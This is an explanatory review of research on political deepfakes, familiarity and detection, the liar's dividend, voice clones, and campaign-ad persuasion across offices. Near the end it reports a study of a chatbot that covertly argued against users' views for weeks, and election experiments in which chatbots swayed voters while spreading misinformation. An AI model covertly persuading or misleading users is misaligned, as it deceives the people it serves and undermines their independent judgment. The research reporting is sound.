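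Seeing the fake twice did more damage among American participants, although it did not make the clip more believable. By the end of the week, the negative feelings toward Pelosi and Buma had largely faded without either having to do anything, perhaps because viewers had years of other impressions of them. If so, a stranger's reputation should recover more slowly or not at all, but Hughes and colleagues did not ask people about Chris again a week later.

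### Video against text, and what fact-checks repair

A fake might do more harm as a video than as a written rumour, and the difference could matter more for some targets than others. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, compared the two in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to an innocent politician, changing viewers' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Text-only fakes did not cause such damage. Videos made with older editing tricks hurt the politician as much as deepfakes did.

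This seems to contradict the Warren experiment, in which text worked as well as video, but Barari and colleagues' main claim was about how many people each format deceived. In the early version of their paper, the video lowered ratings of Warren by 2.9 points more than the headline did, a difference just short of statistical significance. If that difference is real, the headline lowered her ratings by only about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the video's effect. A headline may fool as many people as a video and still hurt the target less, as Dan's results suggest.

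The evidence on fact-checks conflicts too. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Petrova reports that in the Pelosi and Buma experiment, a point-by-point correction straight after the video made people less likely to believe it but did not repair the politicians' reputations. One possible reason is that viewers already found those speeches hard to believe, so there were few false beliefs to correct. A correction should help when people think badly of a politician because they falsely believe he took a bribe.

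It may also matter when viewers learn that a clip is fake. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports no evidence that deepfakes of President Biden changed attitudes towards him when the clips were labelled as fakes. But Biden was also very well known, so it is hard to know how much of this result was due to the labels.

Researchers in Ireland tested fakes that an amateur could make. Their 443 participants were given invented stories, as text, audio or video, about Simon Harris, then the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each invented story came between two true ones. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event, to test for false memories, and gave their opinions of the politicians. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reported that homemade deepfakes could fool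 voters but might be no better at it than plain text.

Famous people may be more exposed to harm from false memories about them. People expect to have seen Harris in the news, so they can mistake an invented story about him for something they half remember, whereas they have no reason to think they once saw a news report about a stranger.

### "It's a deepfake" as an excuse

The existence of deepfakes also lets guilty people dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report evidence of this benefit from several of their own studies. Politicians and other public figures who falsely claimed that a real scandal was fake could gain public support. This happened across the political spectrum, not only among a politician's own supporters. The claim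 was less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report.

Even without a denial, many people are ready to doubt genuine footage that embarrasses their own side. Barari and colleagues' sorting task included real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20 percent of Democrats did. Democrats were also less likely to accept a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, which 58 percent of them thought was authentic, compared with 81 percent of Republicans. Partisans differed much less over the fakes.

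Schiff and colleagues wrote about public figures, and a private person may not be able to use the same excuse. A senator who falsely calls a real video a deepfake has millions of supporters who would like to believe it and reporters who will repeat it, while a plumber filmed shouting abuse at a customer has neither. But the senator's lie also attracts people with the skill and motive to expose it, such as journalists with access to the original footage. If the plumber's employer has only the clip and the plumber's word, the false denial may be very hard to disprove. A candidate for a minor office falls between the two, because some of the party's supporters will want to believe the denial even if they have never heard of the candidate.

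An innocent person shown in the same clip can truthfully say "That isn't me", but viewers may have heard the same claim from people who were lying. The finding that such claims work less well against video is also a disadvantage for anyone truthfully denying a fake one. A well-known politician can at least point out that the statement contradicts their past statements. Someone with no public record has to find other evidence, such as a witness or proof of having been elsewhere, and then get people to look at it.

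### Why these effects cannot be set beside those for a stranger

A single fake moved opinion of Warren by about 0.13 standard deviations and opinion of the Dutch politician Buma by about 0.3. Opinion of Chris differed by more than 2 standard deviations between the good and bad clips. Too many other things differed to attribute the whole gap to fame.

The messages differed greatly, since Chris said terrible things about himself and the Dutch politician made one tasteless pun. A stranger who made the same pun might not have lost much either. The comparison groups also differed. The Chris figure is the difference between a good Chris and a bad one, Barari and colleagues compared people who saw the scandal with people who did not, and Dobber and colleagues compared the fake with the genuine clip.

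Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the effect sizes for strangers. The early Warren results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points on the 100-point scale, presumably because Democrats and Republicans saw her so differently. A fake that lowered her rating by 10 points would therefore have an effect size of 0.29. People who know a stranger only from a single clip have much less to disagree about. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, the same drop would have an effect size of 0.67, and the stranger would look more than twice as vulnerable.

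None of these studies varied the target's fame while holding the fake constant. Pelosi and Buma differed in fame, but also in country, party and script. The studies also include little information about how well viewers knew the targets. Barari and colleagues measured general political knowledge, and Dobber and colleagues asked whether people had voted for the politician's party. Hameleers and colleagues did measure familiarity with Pelosi. Their findings did not change when they adjusted for it, along with education, media literacy and strength of political beliefs, so familiarity did not explain the gap between plausible and implausible fakes. But the adjustment does not show whether people who barely knew Pelosi fell for the fakes more often or thought less of her afterwards.

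Researchers could get closer with a fairly simple experiment. They could ask people inside and outside a state what they already know about its governor, then show them all one fake of the governor. The comparison would be imperfect because residents have more reason to care what their governor says, but every viewer would see the same face saying the same words.

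## Whether viewers spot fakes of familiar people more easily

Viewers who doubted the implausible fakes of Pelosi most often did so because of what she appeared to say. People who know a face or voice well might also notice when it moves or sounds wrong, regardless of the words. If so, a stranger is easier to fake convincingly, because the audience doesn't know how that person normally moves or sounds.

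Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, showed 24 university students 104 silent clips each, about 13 seconds long. Half were genuine, and the rest were deepfakes or showed look-alikes. Some clips were of famous people such as Barack Obama and Tom Cruise. Others were of three actors whom the students knew only from a short introductory video, as Person 1, Person 2 and Person 3. After each clip, the students said whether the person was the one they expected, such as Obama. A "yes" to a fake counted as a false acceptance. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine clips that got a "no".

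The students accepted 31.94 percent of the fakes of famous people and 20.37 percent of the fakes of the barely known actors. They also rejected 28.24 percent of the genuine clips of the actors, compared with 9.61 percent for famous people, so the difference in accepted fakes does not by itself show that fame is a disadvantage.

At these rates, if viewers had judged 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips of each kind of person, they would have accepted as genuine about 122 of the 200 clips of famous people and 92 of the 200 clips of the actors. Recognizing a face made viewers more willing to accept any clip of that person, so they accepted more fakes and rejected fewer genuine clips. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 79.22 percent for famous people and 75.69 percent for the actors.

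Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". They convert the two acceptance rates into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and subtract:

sensitivity = z(share of genuine clips accepted) − z(share of fakes accepted)

Someone who accepts fakes and genuine clips equally often has a sensitivity of zero. The students' pooled answers give a sensitivity of about 1.8 for famous people and 1.4 for the actors. The students were therefore slightly better at telling real from fake when they knew the person, even though they accepted more fakes of famous people.

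With only 24 student viewers and three actors, one actor with a forgettable face could have changed the results a good deal. A bigger problem is that nobody asked the students whether a clip was real, so a student who said that a genuine clip did not show Person 2 may have forgotten what Person 2 looked like.

The fakes of the most famous people may also have been better made. The fakes of the actors and many of the celebrities came from Celeb-DF, a public collection of face swaps all made with the same method. The fakes of Cruise, Obama and Trump came from elsewhere, and AI tools have far more footage of these three to learn from. The students rejected only about 46 percent of these fakes. If these clips made up about a third of all the fakes of famous people, they would account for the whole gap in false acceptance between famous people and the actors.

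The students knew the famous faces well, and accepted fewer than 8 percent of the clips of people who merely looked like Cruise, Obama or Trump. Knowing a face well helps viewers reject an impostor, but it may help less against a deepfake, which copies the famous person's own face.

### Synthetic photographs of celebrities

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, asked viewers directly whether pictures of faces were real. In their first experiment, 110 people each judged 96 pictures, half of them photographs of ordinary people and half ChatGPT images of people who do not exist. Viewers recognized an estimated 20 percent of the synthetic faces as synthetic and accepted 62 percent of the photographs as real. They did worse than chance because they took the invented faces for real more often than the real ones.

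A fake of a celebrity, unlike an invented face, has to look like a specific person. In the next experiment, 115 people judged pictures of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, with each name on the screen. They then rated how familiar they had been with that person's appearance, from 1 to 7. Viewers spotted an estimated 34 percent of the synthetic pictures at the lowest level of familiarity and 29 percent at the highest, a small drop that may be due to chance. Familiarity made a much clearer difference for genuine photographs, with viewers accepting 59 percent at the lowest level and 79 percent at the highest.

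In a third experiment, with 127 new participants, the researchers placed two photographs of the same celebrity, labelled as real, on either side of the picture being judged. Viewers spotted 56 percent of the synthetic pictures, up from 32 percent without the labelled photographs. They also accepted fewer of the genuine pictures, 62 percent instead of 70. Familiarity with the celebrity again helped mainly in recognising genuine pictures.

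| | Fakes accepted, little-known person | Fakes accepted, well-known person | Genuine rejected, little-known person | Genuine rejected, well-known person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arisoy and colleagues, silent video | 20% | 32% | 28% | 10% |
| Kramer and colleagues, single picture | 66% | 71% | 41% | 21% |
| Kramer and colleagues, with two labelled photographs | 45% | 43% | 45% | 31% |

Viewers' accuracy depended on having labelled pictures for comparison. When a further 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one, if any, was synthetic, they found the synthetic one an estimated 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among the four possible answers. Familiarity did help in this test, with the estimate rising from 22 percent at the lowest level of familiarity to 31 percent at the highest. The need for labelled pictures puts people with little public footage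 at a disadvantage. A viewer can compare a suspicious picture of a film star with thousands of older ones from newspapers and agencies, but may have no picture of a school secretary that they know to be genuine.

### Studies that point the other way

In an earlier British experiment with 1,093 people, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, used a high-quality deepfake of Tom Cruise. People who knew Cruise well did no better than the others at spotting it. One group watched the deepfake among four genuine clips without any warning, and 32.9 percent of them reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 percent of a group who saw only genuine clips. A third group was told beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and 21.6 percent of them picked out only the fake.

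This result gives little information about fakes of strangers, because all participants first watched a minute of a genuine interview with Cruise. They also rated their familiarity with him at about 7 out of 10 on average, so few can have been new to him.

The best evidence that familiarity helps comes from *Conspiracy thinking and social media use* (Nas and de Kleijn, 2024). Its 130 participants, whose average age was 20, judged 174 silent clips from Celeb-DF as real or fake and said whether they knew each celebrity. Knowing the celebrity raised the odds of a correct answer by 124 percent. A viewer who gets 75 percent of clips right when the celebrity is unfamiliar would therefore get about 87 percent right when the celebrity is familiar.

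Viewers answering "real" more often cannot explain this improvement. Fakes made up 115 of the 174 clips, so that change alone would have added more errors on the fakes than it removed on the genuine clips. If knowing a celebrity had changed the error rates as it did for Arisoy's students, overall accuracy in this set would have fallen by about one percentage point.

In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies and also listed familiarity as something that improves detection, but they based this on only two of the studies. More than half of the publications they reviewed used fakes of ordinary people.

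The conflict may come partly from what viewers were doing. Nas and de Kleijn told people to hunt for fakes and offered €10 to the best performer, while Arisoy's students did not know the experiment was about deepfakes. But Kramer's participants also knew what they were looking for, and familiarity clearly helped them find synthetic pictures in only one of the three celebrity experiments, the one with unlabelled pictures. Alternatively, knowing a face may help only when the fake has noticeable flaws. Celeb-DF dates from around 2020, and ChatGPT's pictures are newer. Moving faces may also show more flaws than still ones. If flaws are the explanation, the advantage that Nas and de Kleijn found should shrink as the tools improve, but nobody has tested the same viewers on old and new fakes of the same people.

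*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) describes an experiment that used clips of well-known figures. People identified genuine clips more reliably than fakes, and they were worse at judging their own accuracy on the fakes. The researchers suggest that a familiar face may have led people to overestimate their ability.

### Voices, friends and relatives

Celebrities are a poor stand-in for people viewers know personally. Someone who has heard a colleague speak every day for ten years may know that voice better than a fan knows a film star's.

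Research on famous voices is limited and inconsistent. For *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025), López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues cloned the voices of Spanish celebrities from a minute or two of speech each. Their 28 Spanish listeners told real interview clips from cloned ones with 76.7 percent accuracy when they knew the voice and 73.9 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80 percent for familiar voices and about 50 percent for unfamiliar ones.

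Listeners are bad at telling clones of strangers' voices from real recordings. In one study, they judged 58 percent of clones and only 62 percent of real recordings to be human, according to Live Science's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. The paper behind those figures, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used voices the listeners did not know. It raises the possibility that the same clone would be less convincing to the speaker's friend or partner, because people remember the voices of those close to them very well.

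*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* offers some support for the idea that people spot fakes of familiar people more easily. In its experiment, pairs of people who knew each other had their voices recorded and cloned, and both they and strangers listened to the results. People who knew the voice rated the clone as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recording, or about the same, while strangers tended to prefer the clone. Listeners rated personality and were not asked to identify the fake, so the experiment shows only that acquaintances hear a difference, not that they would recognize the clone as a fake.

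People may not recognize a fake of a familiar voice on the telephone. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a staged scam call tested with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using one person's cloned voice and a number that the other trusted. The combination was highly persuasive. But a familiar number makes a call more credible before anyone speaks, and the sample was tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how convincing the voice would have been without the number.

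No study seems to have asked people to pick out deepfake videos of their own friends, relatives or colleagues. Private targets need this test because the people who matter most to a teacher's reputation, for example, include some who know the teacher very well and many parents who have met the teacher only twice.

### What doubt does to a real denial

The evidence does not show that fakes of strangers are much harder to spot. Familiarity clearly helped viewers spot older face swaps, but it helped at most modestly with newer synthetic pictures, and the students in Arisoy's study accepted fewer fakes of people they barely knew. Unfamiliarity affected judgments of genuine material more consistently, as viewers in both recent experiments rejected it more often when they did not know the person.

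An unknown person who films a truthful denial may therefore be disbelieved more often than a celebrity would be. In the earlier invented example, a famous target's denial reaches 80 percent of the people who saw the fake, and an unknown target's reaches 10 percent. Kramer and colleagues found that viewers accepted 79 percent of genuine clips of very familiar people and 59 percent of those of unfamiliar people. At those rates, about 63 percent of the people who saw the fake would see and believe the famous target's denial, compared with about 6 percent for the unknown target's. Most of that difference still comes from reach. Disbelief matters more in a workplace or school, where a denial might reach almost everybody, although more of those viewers will know the person.

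These rates probably overstate how many people would think the denial itself was AI-made. Participants in the experiments were looking for fakes, and few people have a reason to forge someone else's denial. People are more likely to doubt the evidence that comes with it, such as the original recording that a forger altered or footage of the target somewhere else at the time.

Little-known people face a further difficulty that the experiments did not reproduce. Arisoy's students first saw each actor in a genuine video, and everyone in the Cruise experiment began with a genuine interview. People who first see a private person in a deepfake will judge later footage against the fake. If that person then denies it on video, and their real voice is higher or their face looks a little different, the denial may seem wrong.

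Warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt genuine videos. Among the people whom Lewis and colleagues warned, 78.4 percent failed to single out the fake, and all of those who failed called at least one genuine clip fake. The warning encouraged this by saying that "at least one" clip was fake, but *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) also cites research suggesting that warnings may make people more likely to reject genuine clips without helping them spot fakes. Anger may have a similar effect. Somoray and colleagues describe an experiment in which angry participants were more likely to mistake real videos for deepfakes, and a clip of a teacher abusing pupils is likely to anger viewers.

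In Kramer's third experiment, viewers spotted more fakes when someone else had told them which photographs were real. This suggests that an employer or a local newspaper that publishes verified footage may help an unknown target more than the target's own video can. Verified footage would not fully protect the target, though, because viewers who recognized the fake Chris as a fake still thought worse of him.

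## Biden and Trump in 2020: new information about the lesser-known candidate

Messages from the 2020 US presidential campaign allow a fairer comparison of well-known and less-known targets than the experiments with fakes do, because voters knew the two candidates to different degrees. Donald Trump had been in the news every day for four years. Joe Biden had been vice-president for eight years, but he left office in January 2017, and many voters knew much less about him. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used this difference to test whether new information sways people more when they know less to begin with.

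### Why campaigns persuade so few people

Broockman and Kalla wanted to explain a pattern in their own earlier work. In 2018 they had combined 40 field experiments, in which campaigns tried to persuade some randomly chosen voters and left others alone, and added nine of their own. On average, the campaigns had no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Kalla described two exceptions in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*. Persuasion worked better in nonpartisan races. It also worked early in a campaign, but the gains faded, and the same messages no longer worked close to Election Day.

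One possible explanation is what Kalla calls "partisan intoxication," the idea that voters resist information that goes against their party, have little motive to form accurate beliefs about candidates, and become more partisan as the election approaches. The other is that voters learn about the candidates as the campaign goes on, so each new fact counts for less.

Both theories fit both exceptions. In a nonpartisan race, voters have no party label to be loyal to, and they also tend to know little about the candidates. In the last weeks of a campaign, voters' loyalties harden, and they also learn more about the candidates.

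The 2020 race could separate the two theories because the same voters, with the same loyalties, were judging both men at the same time. If loyalty makes people ignore information, messages about either man should have very little effect, and any shift should come from wavering partisans returning to their own side. If people are learning, messages about Biden should have more effect than messages about Trump and should move some voters across party lines, and specific messages should work better than vague ones.

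### What moved voters

Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned nearly 100,000 people to receive a message for or against Biden, a message for or against Trump, or no message. They then asked each person how they would vote if the election were held that day. Across hundreds of messages, those about Biden, both for and against, moved the margin between the candidates by about 4 points. The margin would change by that much if two in every hundred voters switched from one candidate to the other. Messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5 points.

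Messages in favour of Biden won over some Republicans as well as bringing Democrats back to their party, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. Specific messages about either man were more persuasive than vague ones, and the difference was larger for Biden. One of the three most persuasive messages in his favour was about his childhood in Scranton, Pennsylvania, where his father struggled to find work as factories closed. Another was about bills he had helped to pass with Republican votes. Although Biden had been vice-president for eight years, voters still changed their minds when they learned basic facts about his life and record.

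People who read messages about a particular failing of Trump's rated him lower on that subject, but their overall opinion of him hardly changed. Broockman and Kalla later suggested that voters already knew he had made many mistakes as president and thought his character questionable, so even a bad fact that was new to them did not surprise them. In the learning model, both this lack of surprise and the weight of prior knowledge protect a well-known target.

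The 4-point effect is immediate, since people gave their vote choice right after the message. Kalla told Grossmann that he would not expect effects of that size in a real campaign, and that the comparison between the candidates mattered more than either number. He also acknowledged that this was one election between two unusual men. Voters may have reacted differently to Biden for reasons other than how well they knew him, for example because the messages about him were better written.

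In August 2024 Broockman and Kalla ran a similar test with Kamala Harris, another less familiar Democrat. *What's better than calling Trump weird?* describes a survey of over 100,000 people who each saw one of 76 video ads or a control ad. Only ads that praised Harris won votes for her. Attacks on Trump made a few of his supporters indifferent but did not bring them over to Harris. Broockman and Kalla, who collected the data as advisers to Democratic consultants, called the results essentially identical to those of 2020.

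The 2024 survey is a weaker test, though, because its ads only praised Harris and only attacked Trump. Voters may have been responding to the tone of the ads rather than to how well they knew the candidate. Most political fakes are attacks, and the survey tested none on Harris. The 2020 experiments are more useful here because they included attacks on Biden, which also worked.

### Forty-nine ads and little variation

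The best-known evidence against the idea that some candidates are easier to damage comes from the 2016 presidential race. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments that tested 49 ads on 34,000 people over 29 weeks between March and November of that year. In most weeks, the researchers recruited 1,000 Americans and showed some of them one or two presidential campaign ads and others an ad for car insurance. All of them then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

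The average ad moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers wanted. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the effect size would be roughly 0.03, less than a quarter of the fake scandal's effect on Elizabeth Warren's ratings. The average ad moved the vote by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Coppock and his colleagues then looked for circumstances in which ads worked much better, and found hardly any. Attacks worked about as well as praise. It made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group had paid for the ad, whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state. The same ad worked about equally well whenever they tested it.

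General-election ads moved ratings more than primary ads did, the opposite of what the learning theory predicts. The theory expects ads to work better in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates and the party label does not help them choose. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives a corrected difference of 0.123 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. One result does support the theory. In one of the two analyses of voting, the effect of ads shrank by about 0.9 percentage points a month as the election approached, a monthly drop larger than the average effect.

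But the researchers varied almost everything except how well voters knew the target. By the errata's count, 24 of the 49 ads attacked Trump, 11 attacked Hillary Clinton, six promoted Clinton and three promoted Trump. That leaves five for all the other candidates, including Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz and John Kasich. Kasich, the governor of Ohio, was the least famous of these. The estimate for his advertising was 0.18 points lower than for Clinton's, with a margin of error of almost 0.3 points, so it cannot show whether people were easier or harder to persuade about him.

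### Lower offices

Voters are much less familiar with a candidate for the House of Representatives or for state treasurer than with any presidential nominee. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (2024), by Hewitt, Tappin and colleagues including Broockman and Coppock, covers such candidates. It uses the complete archive of experiments that Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns, ran on video ads about candidates from the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive includes 617 ads in 146 experiments with more than 500,000 people. Campaigns could not hold back the tests that went badly, so the archive is free of the bias that arises when people publish only their successes.

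In 2020 the average presidential ad moved the vote by 0.8 percentage points, close to Coppock's estimate of 0.7. The average ad for a lower office moved it by 1.2 points. In 2018, when there was no presidential race, the average ad for a lower office moved it by 2.3 points.

The learning theory predicts this order, but something other than the level of office also matters a great deal, because the gap between lower offices in 2018 and lower offices in 2020 is larger than the gap between lower offices and the presidency in 2020. Some of the 2018 surveys also let people answer "no opinion", and the team had to leave those answers out. People who had not seen a campaign ad chose that answer more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidate, so the true effect in 2018 may be higher or lower than 2.3 points. All the ads were for Democrats or against Republicans.

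Hewitt and colleagues also found nothing in an ad's content that reliably predicted how well it would work. Ads that gave voters new facts did not do consistently better, which is hard to reconcile with Broockman and Kalla's result on specific messages. One difference is that Broockman and Kalla deliberately wrote specific and vague messages. The Swayable ads differed in many ways at once, and research assistants judged afterwards how informative each one was.

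Evidence from real votes points more clearly to lower offices. Vavreck and two other political scientists studied television advertising in more than 4,500 general election races between 2000 and 2018, for offices from president down to state treasurer. One of their two designs compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different television markets. Voters in two such counties are much alike and choose among the same candidates for statewide office, but they may see very different numbers of ads. The researchers also allowed for lasting differences between the counties.

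| Office | Vote share gained from a lead of 100 airings (points) | Swing between the most lopsided ad campaigns (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

One broadcast of an ad helped a candidate for treasurer about 17 times as much as it helped a candidate for president. But candidates for treasurer buy far fewer ads, so the largest swing that advertising could plausibly produce in their races was only about three times as large as in a presidential race. That swing was 1.5 points, enough to decide only a close election.

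Vavreck and her co-authors checked whether knowledge could explain the difference. In surveys, nearly everybody could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 percent could not rate House or Senate candidates. Almost half could not say whether House candidates were liberal or conservative. An extra 100 ad airings reduced "don't know" answers about 16 times as much in House races as in presidential ones. The researchers found no consistent sign that ads worked by getting more of one party's supporters to vote. If that were the main reason, ads for one office should also have helped the party's candidates for other offices, but they did not reliably do so.

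Ballots in these general elections showed a party next to almost every name. Ads still did more for lesser-known candidates, so a party label does not remove the advantage of being well known, though it may reduce it.

### How the results fit together

The two studies' findings are compatible, because messages about Biden can have nearly three times the effect of messages about Trump and still have a small effect. Coppock and his colleagues found that an ad changed the vote by 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across experiments. Broockman and Kalla's gap between Biden and Trump messages was 2.5 points on the margin, or about 1.25 points on one candidate's share. A difference of that size would be easy to miss in experiments that mostly tested ads about Clinton and Trump.

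The average effect of zero in field experiments doesn't refute the learning theory either, because most voters know a good deal about the candidates by the end of a partisan general election, and many pay little attention to leaflets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much an effect can shrink outside a survey. They built a chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The topic came up so rarely that 40 percent of those users never saw an argument about it, and opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot in a survey moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. If Broockman and Kalla's effects shrank by the same factor, a message about Biden would move the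 margin by 0.4 points and one about Trump by 0.15, with the ratio between them unchanged.

How long the effects last matters as much as their size. Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot praise social media to people they had paid to discuss it. Participants' opinion of social media rose by 0.168 standard deviations at first and was still 0.101 higher three weeks later. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) cite two earlier studies in which the effect of campaign ads faded fast. They also found that online ads with more than a million views made little difference to real votes.

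Loyalty still explains part of the pattern. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025) confirmed in survey and field experiments that ordinary campaign messages do not change which party Americans identify with. A Republican can come to like Biden a little more and remain a Republican. Kalla also agreed with Grossmann that some of what looks like blind loyalty may be accumulated knowledge, because the party label is information.

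*Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*, which surveyed voters in 27 congressional districts in 2024, supports this. Primary voters, who could not rely on party reputations, were worse than general election voters at working out which candidate agreed with them. But when people learned that a candidate agreed with them on an issue, they became about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate in both kinds of election. A simple learning theory would predict a larger effect in primaries. Perhaps the effect depends on whether people already know that particular fact, and in both primaries and general elections, most people do not know where a candidate for Congress stands on a given issue.

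The 2020 experiments compared two famous people. In the learning model, if messages about Biden and Trump were equally far from what voters already thought, a ratio of 4 to 1.5 means that prior knowledge of Biden had a little over a third of the weight of prior knowledge of Trump. If Trump's weight is 49, the figure invented for a famous target, Biden's is about 18, compared with 4 for the invented unknown target. The television results suggest that the pattern continues below Biden, at least as far as state treasurers, but state treasurers, unlike teachers, still have a party, a campaign and some money for a reply. No experiment on campaign messages included a teacher.

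### From campaign messages to fakes

The messages in these studies were campaign arguments about what candidates had done or would do. They were one-sided and some were vague, but none described an invented event. There are equally good reasons to think a fake could do more or less harm than an honest attack.

Specific messages worked better, and a forger can be as specific as he likes. He can also invent conduct that nobody expected, whereas honest attacks on Trump failed partly because voters already expected the worst of him. But surprise makes a fake harder to believe, as it did with the implausible fakes of Nancy Pelosi. Viewers who learn that a clip is fake may also discount it, which does not usually happen to an honest ad. The Warren experiment, which included a genuine attack ad, found no significant difference between the ad and the fake.

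In experiments before elections in three countries, short conversations with a chatbot moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less. The most persuasive bots gave the most information, and also the most misinformation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he said that the bots' claims need not be accurate, and that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out. So a message can persuade people without being true. But people seldom find out which of a chatbot's claims are false, while a video of a politician may attract reporters within hours.

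If viewers believe fakes of well-known and little-known people equally, a fake of Biden should have done more harm than a fake of Trump with equally damaging content, in roughly the proportion that Broockman and Kalla measured. The experiments on spotting fakes are consistent with equal belief, since they found only modest differences between familiar and unfamiliar faces. But those experiments were about faces and voices, and most of them did not test whether viewers knew enough about a person to doubt the words attributed to them.

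In their 2024 research, Broockman and Kalla found that half of swing-state voters did not know that Harris, then vice-president, opposed cuts to Social Security, the public pension. A fake clip in which she promised to cut it would have contradicted nothing those voters knew about her personally, and only her party would have made it seem odd.

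## Attack advertising in US Senate races: challengers against incumbents

Most research on Senate races suggests that challengers gain more from attacking sitting senators than senators gain from attacking challengers. If little-known candidates were the easiest to damage, the reverse should be true.

Richard Lau and Gerald Pomper studied the Senate elections of 1992 to 2002 in their 2004 book, *Negative Campaigning*. They used newspaper accounts to judge how negative each candidate's campaign was, then compared this with the results of 191 races and with the votes that 6,283 people reported in a long-running academic survey. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) summarizes those results as effect sizes, along with the results of a similar study by Bratcher of Senate races from 1986 to 1998. A negative effect size means that candidates who attacked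 more did worse.

| Study | Incumbent attacks | Challenger attacks | Open seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Pomper, election results | −0.64 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Lau and Pomper, survey | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Bratcher, election results | −0.32 | 0.22 | −0.14 |

In Lau and Pomper's data, incumbents' losses from attacking were statistically significant, but challengers' gains were not. So attacking seems to have hurt incumbents and may have helped challengers a little. Bratcher's figures are only partly independent evidence, because both studies cover the elections of 1992 to 1998.

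For results that do not come from comparing two groups in an experiment, Lau and colleagues generally used the formula d = 2t/√df, where t is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and df is roughly the number of cases. By that formula, a d of −0.64 is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.3 between how much an incumbent attacked and how well the incumbent did. The d values do not measure how many votes a candidate lost by attacking.

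### Attacking because you are losing

In *Reexamining the Effects of Electoral Competition on Negative Advertising*, Banda studied 374 campaigns for senator and governor between 2000 and 2018 and found that incumbents of both parties became more negative as their races tightened. The pattern among challengers was mixed.

This can make a useful attack look harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 comfortable incumbents would each win 58 percent of the vote without attacking, and 100 struggling ones would each win 48 percent. Attacking adds one point to any incumbent's share. If 10 of the comfortable incumbents and 80 of the struggling ones attack, the attackers average 50.1 percent and the others 56.2, so attacking appears to lower an incumbent's share by about six points even though it raises it by one.

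A poll in October partly reflects the attacks of September. If a September attack raised a candidate's support by two points, comparing that candidate only with others at the same level in October hides the gain. The usual way of adjusting for polls therefore introduces an error, but ignoring them means comparing candidates whose support may have differed before the attacks.

The political scientist Matthew Blackwell borrowed a solution from biostatistics, which has to account for doctors changing a patient's treatment as the patient's condition changes. He estimated how likely each candidate was to attack in each week, given the polls and both sides' advertising up to then, and gave more weight to candidates who did something unlikely. In the invented example, a comfortable incumbent had a 10 percent chance of attacking, so each one who attacked counts ten times. A struggling incumbent had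 an 80 percent chance, so each one who attacked counts 1.25 times. Once the incumbents who stayed positive are weighted in the same way, both groups have the same mix of comfortable and struggling incumbents. Their averages are 54 and 53 percent, which gives the correct answer. Over a whole campaign, a candidate's weight is 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of what the candidate did each week.

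*Estimating dynamic treatment regimes* is an early poster by Blackwell on 68 races for senator and governor in 2000 and 2002. Blackwell estimated that each extra week of negative advertising raised a Democratic candidate's vote share by 0.91 points. Adjusting for polls in the usual way cut the estimate to 0.37. Leaving the polls out gave 0.87, so the bias from candidates attacking when behind was small in these races, at least with incumbents and non-incumbents pooled.

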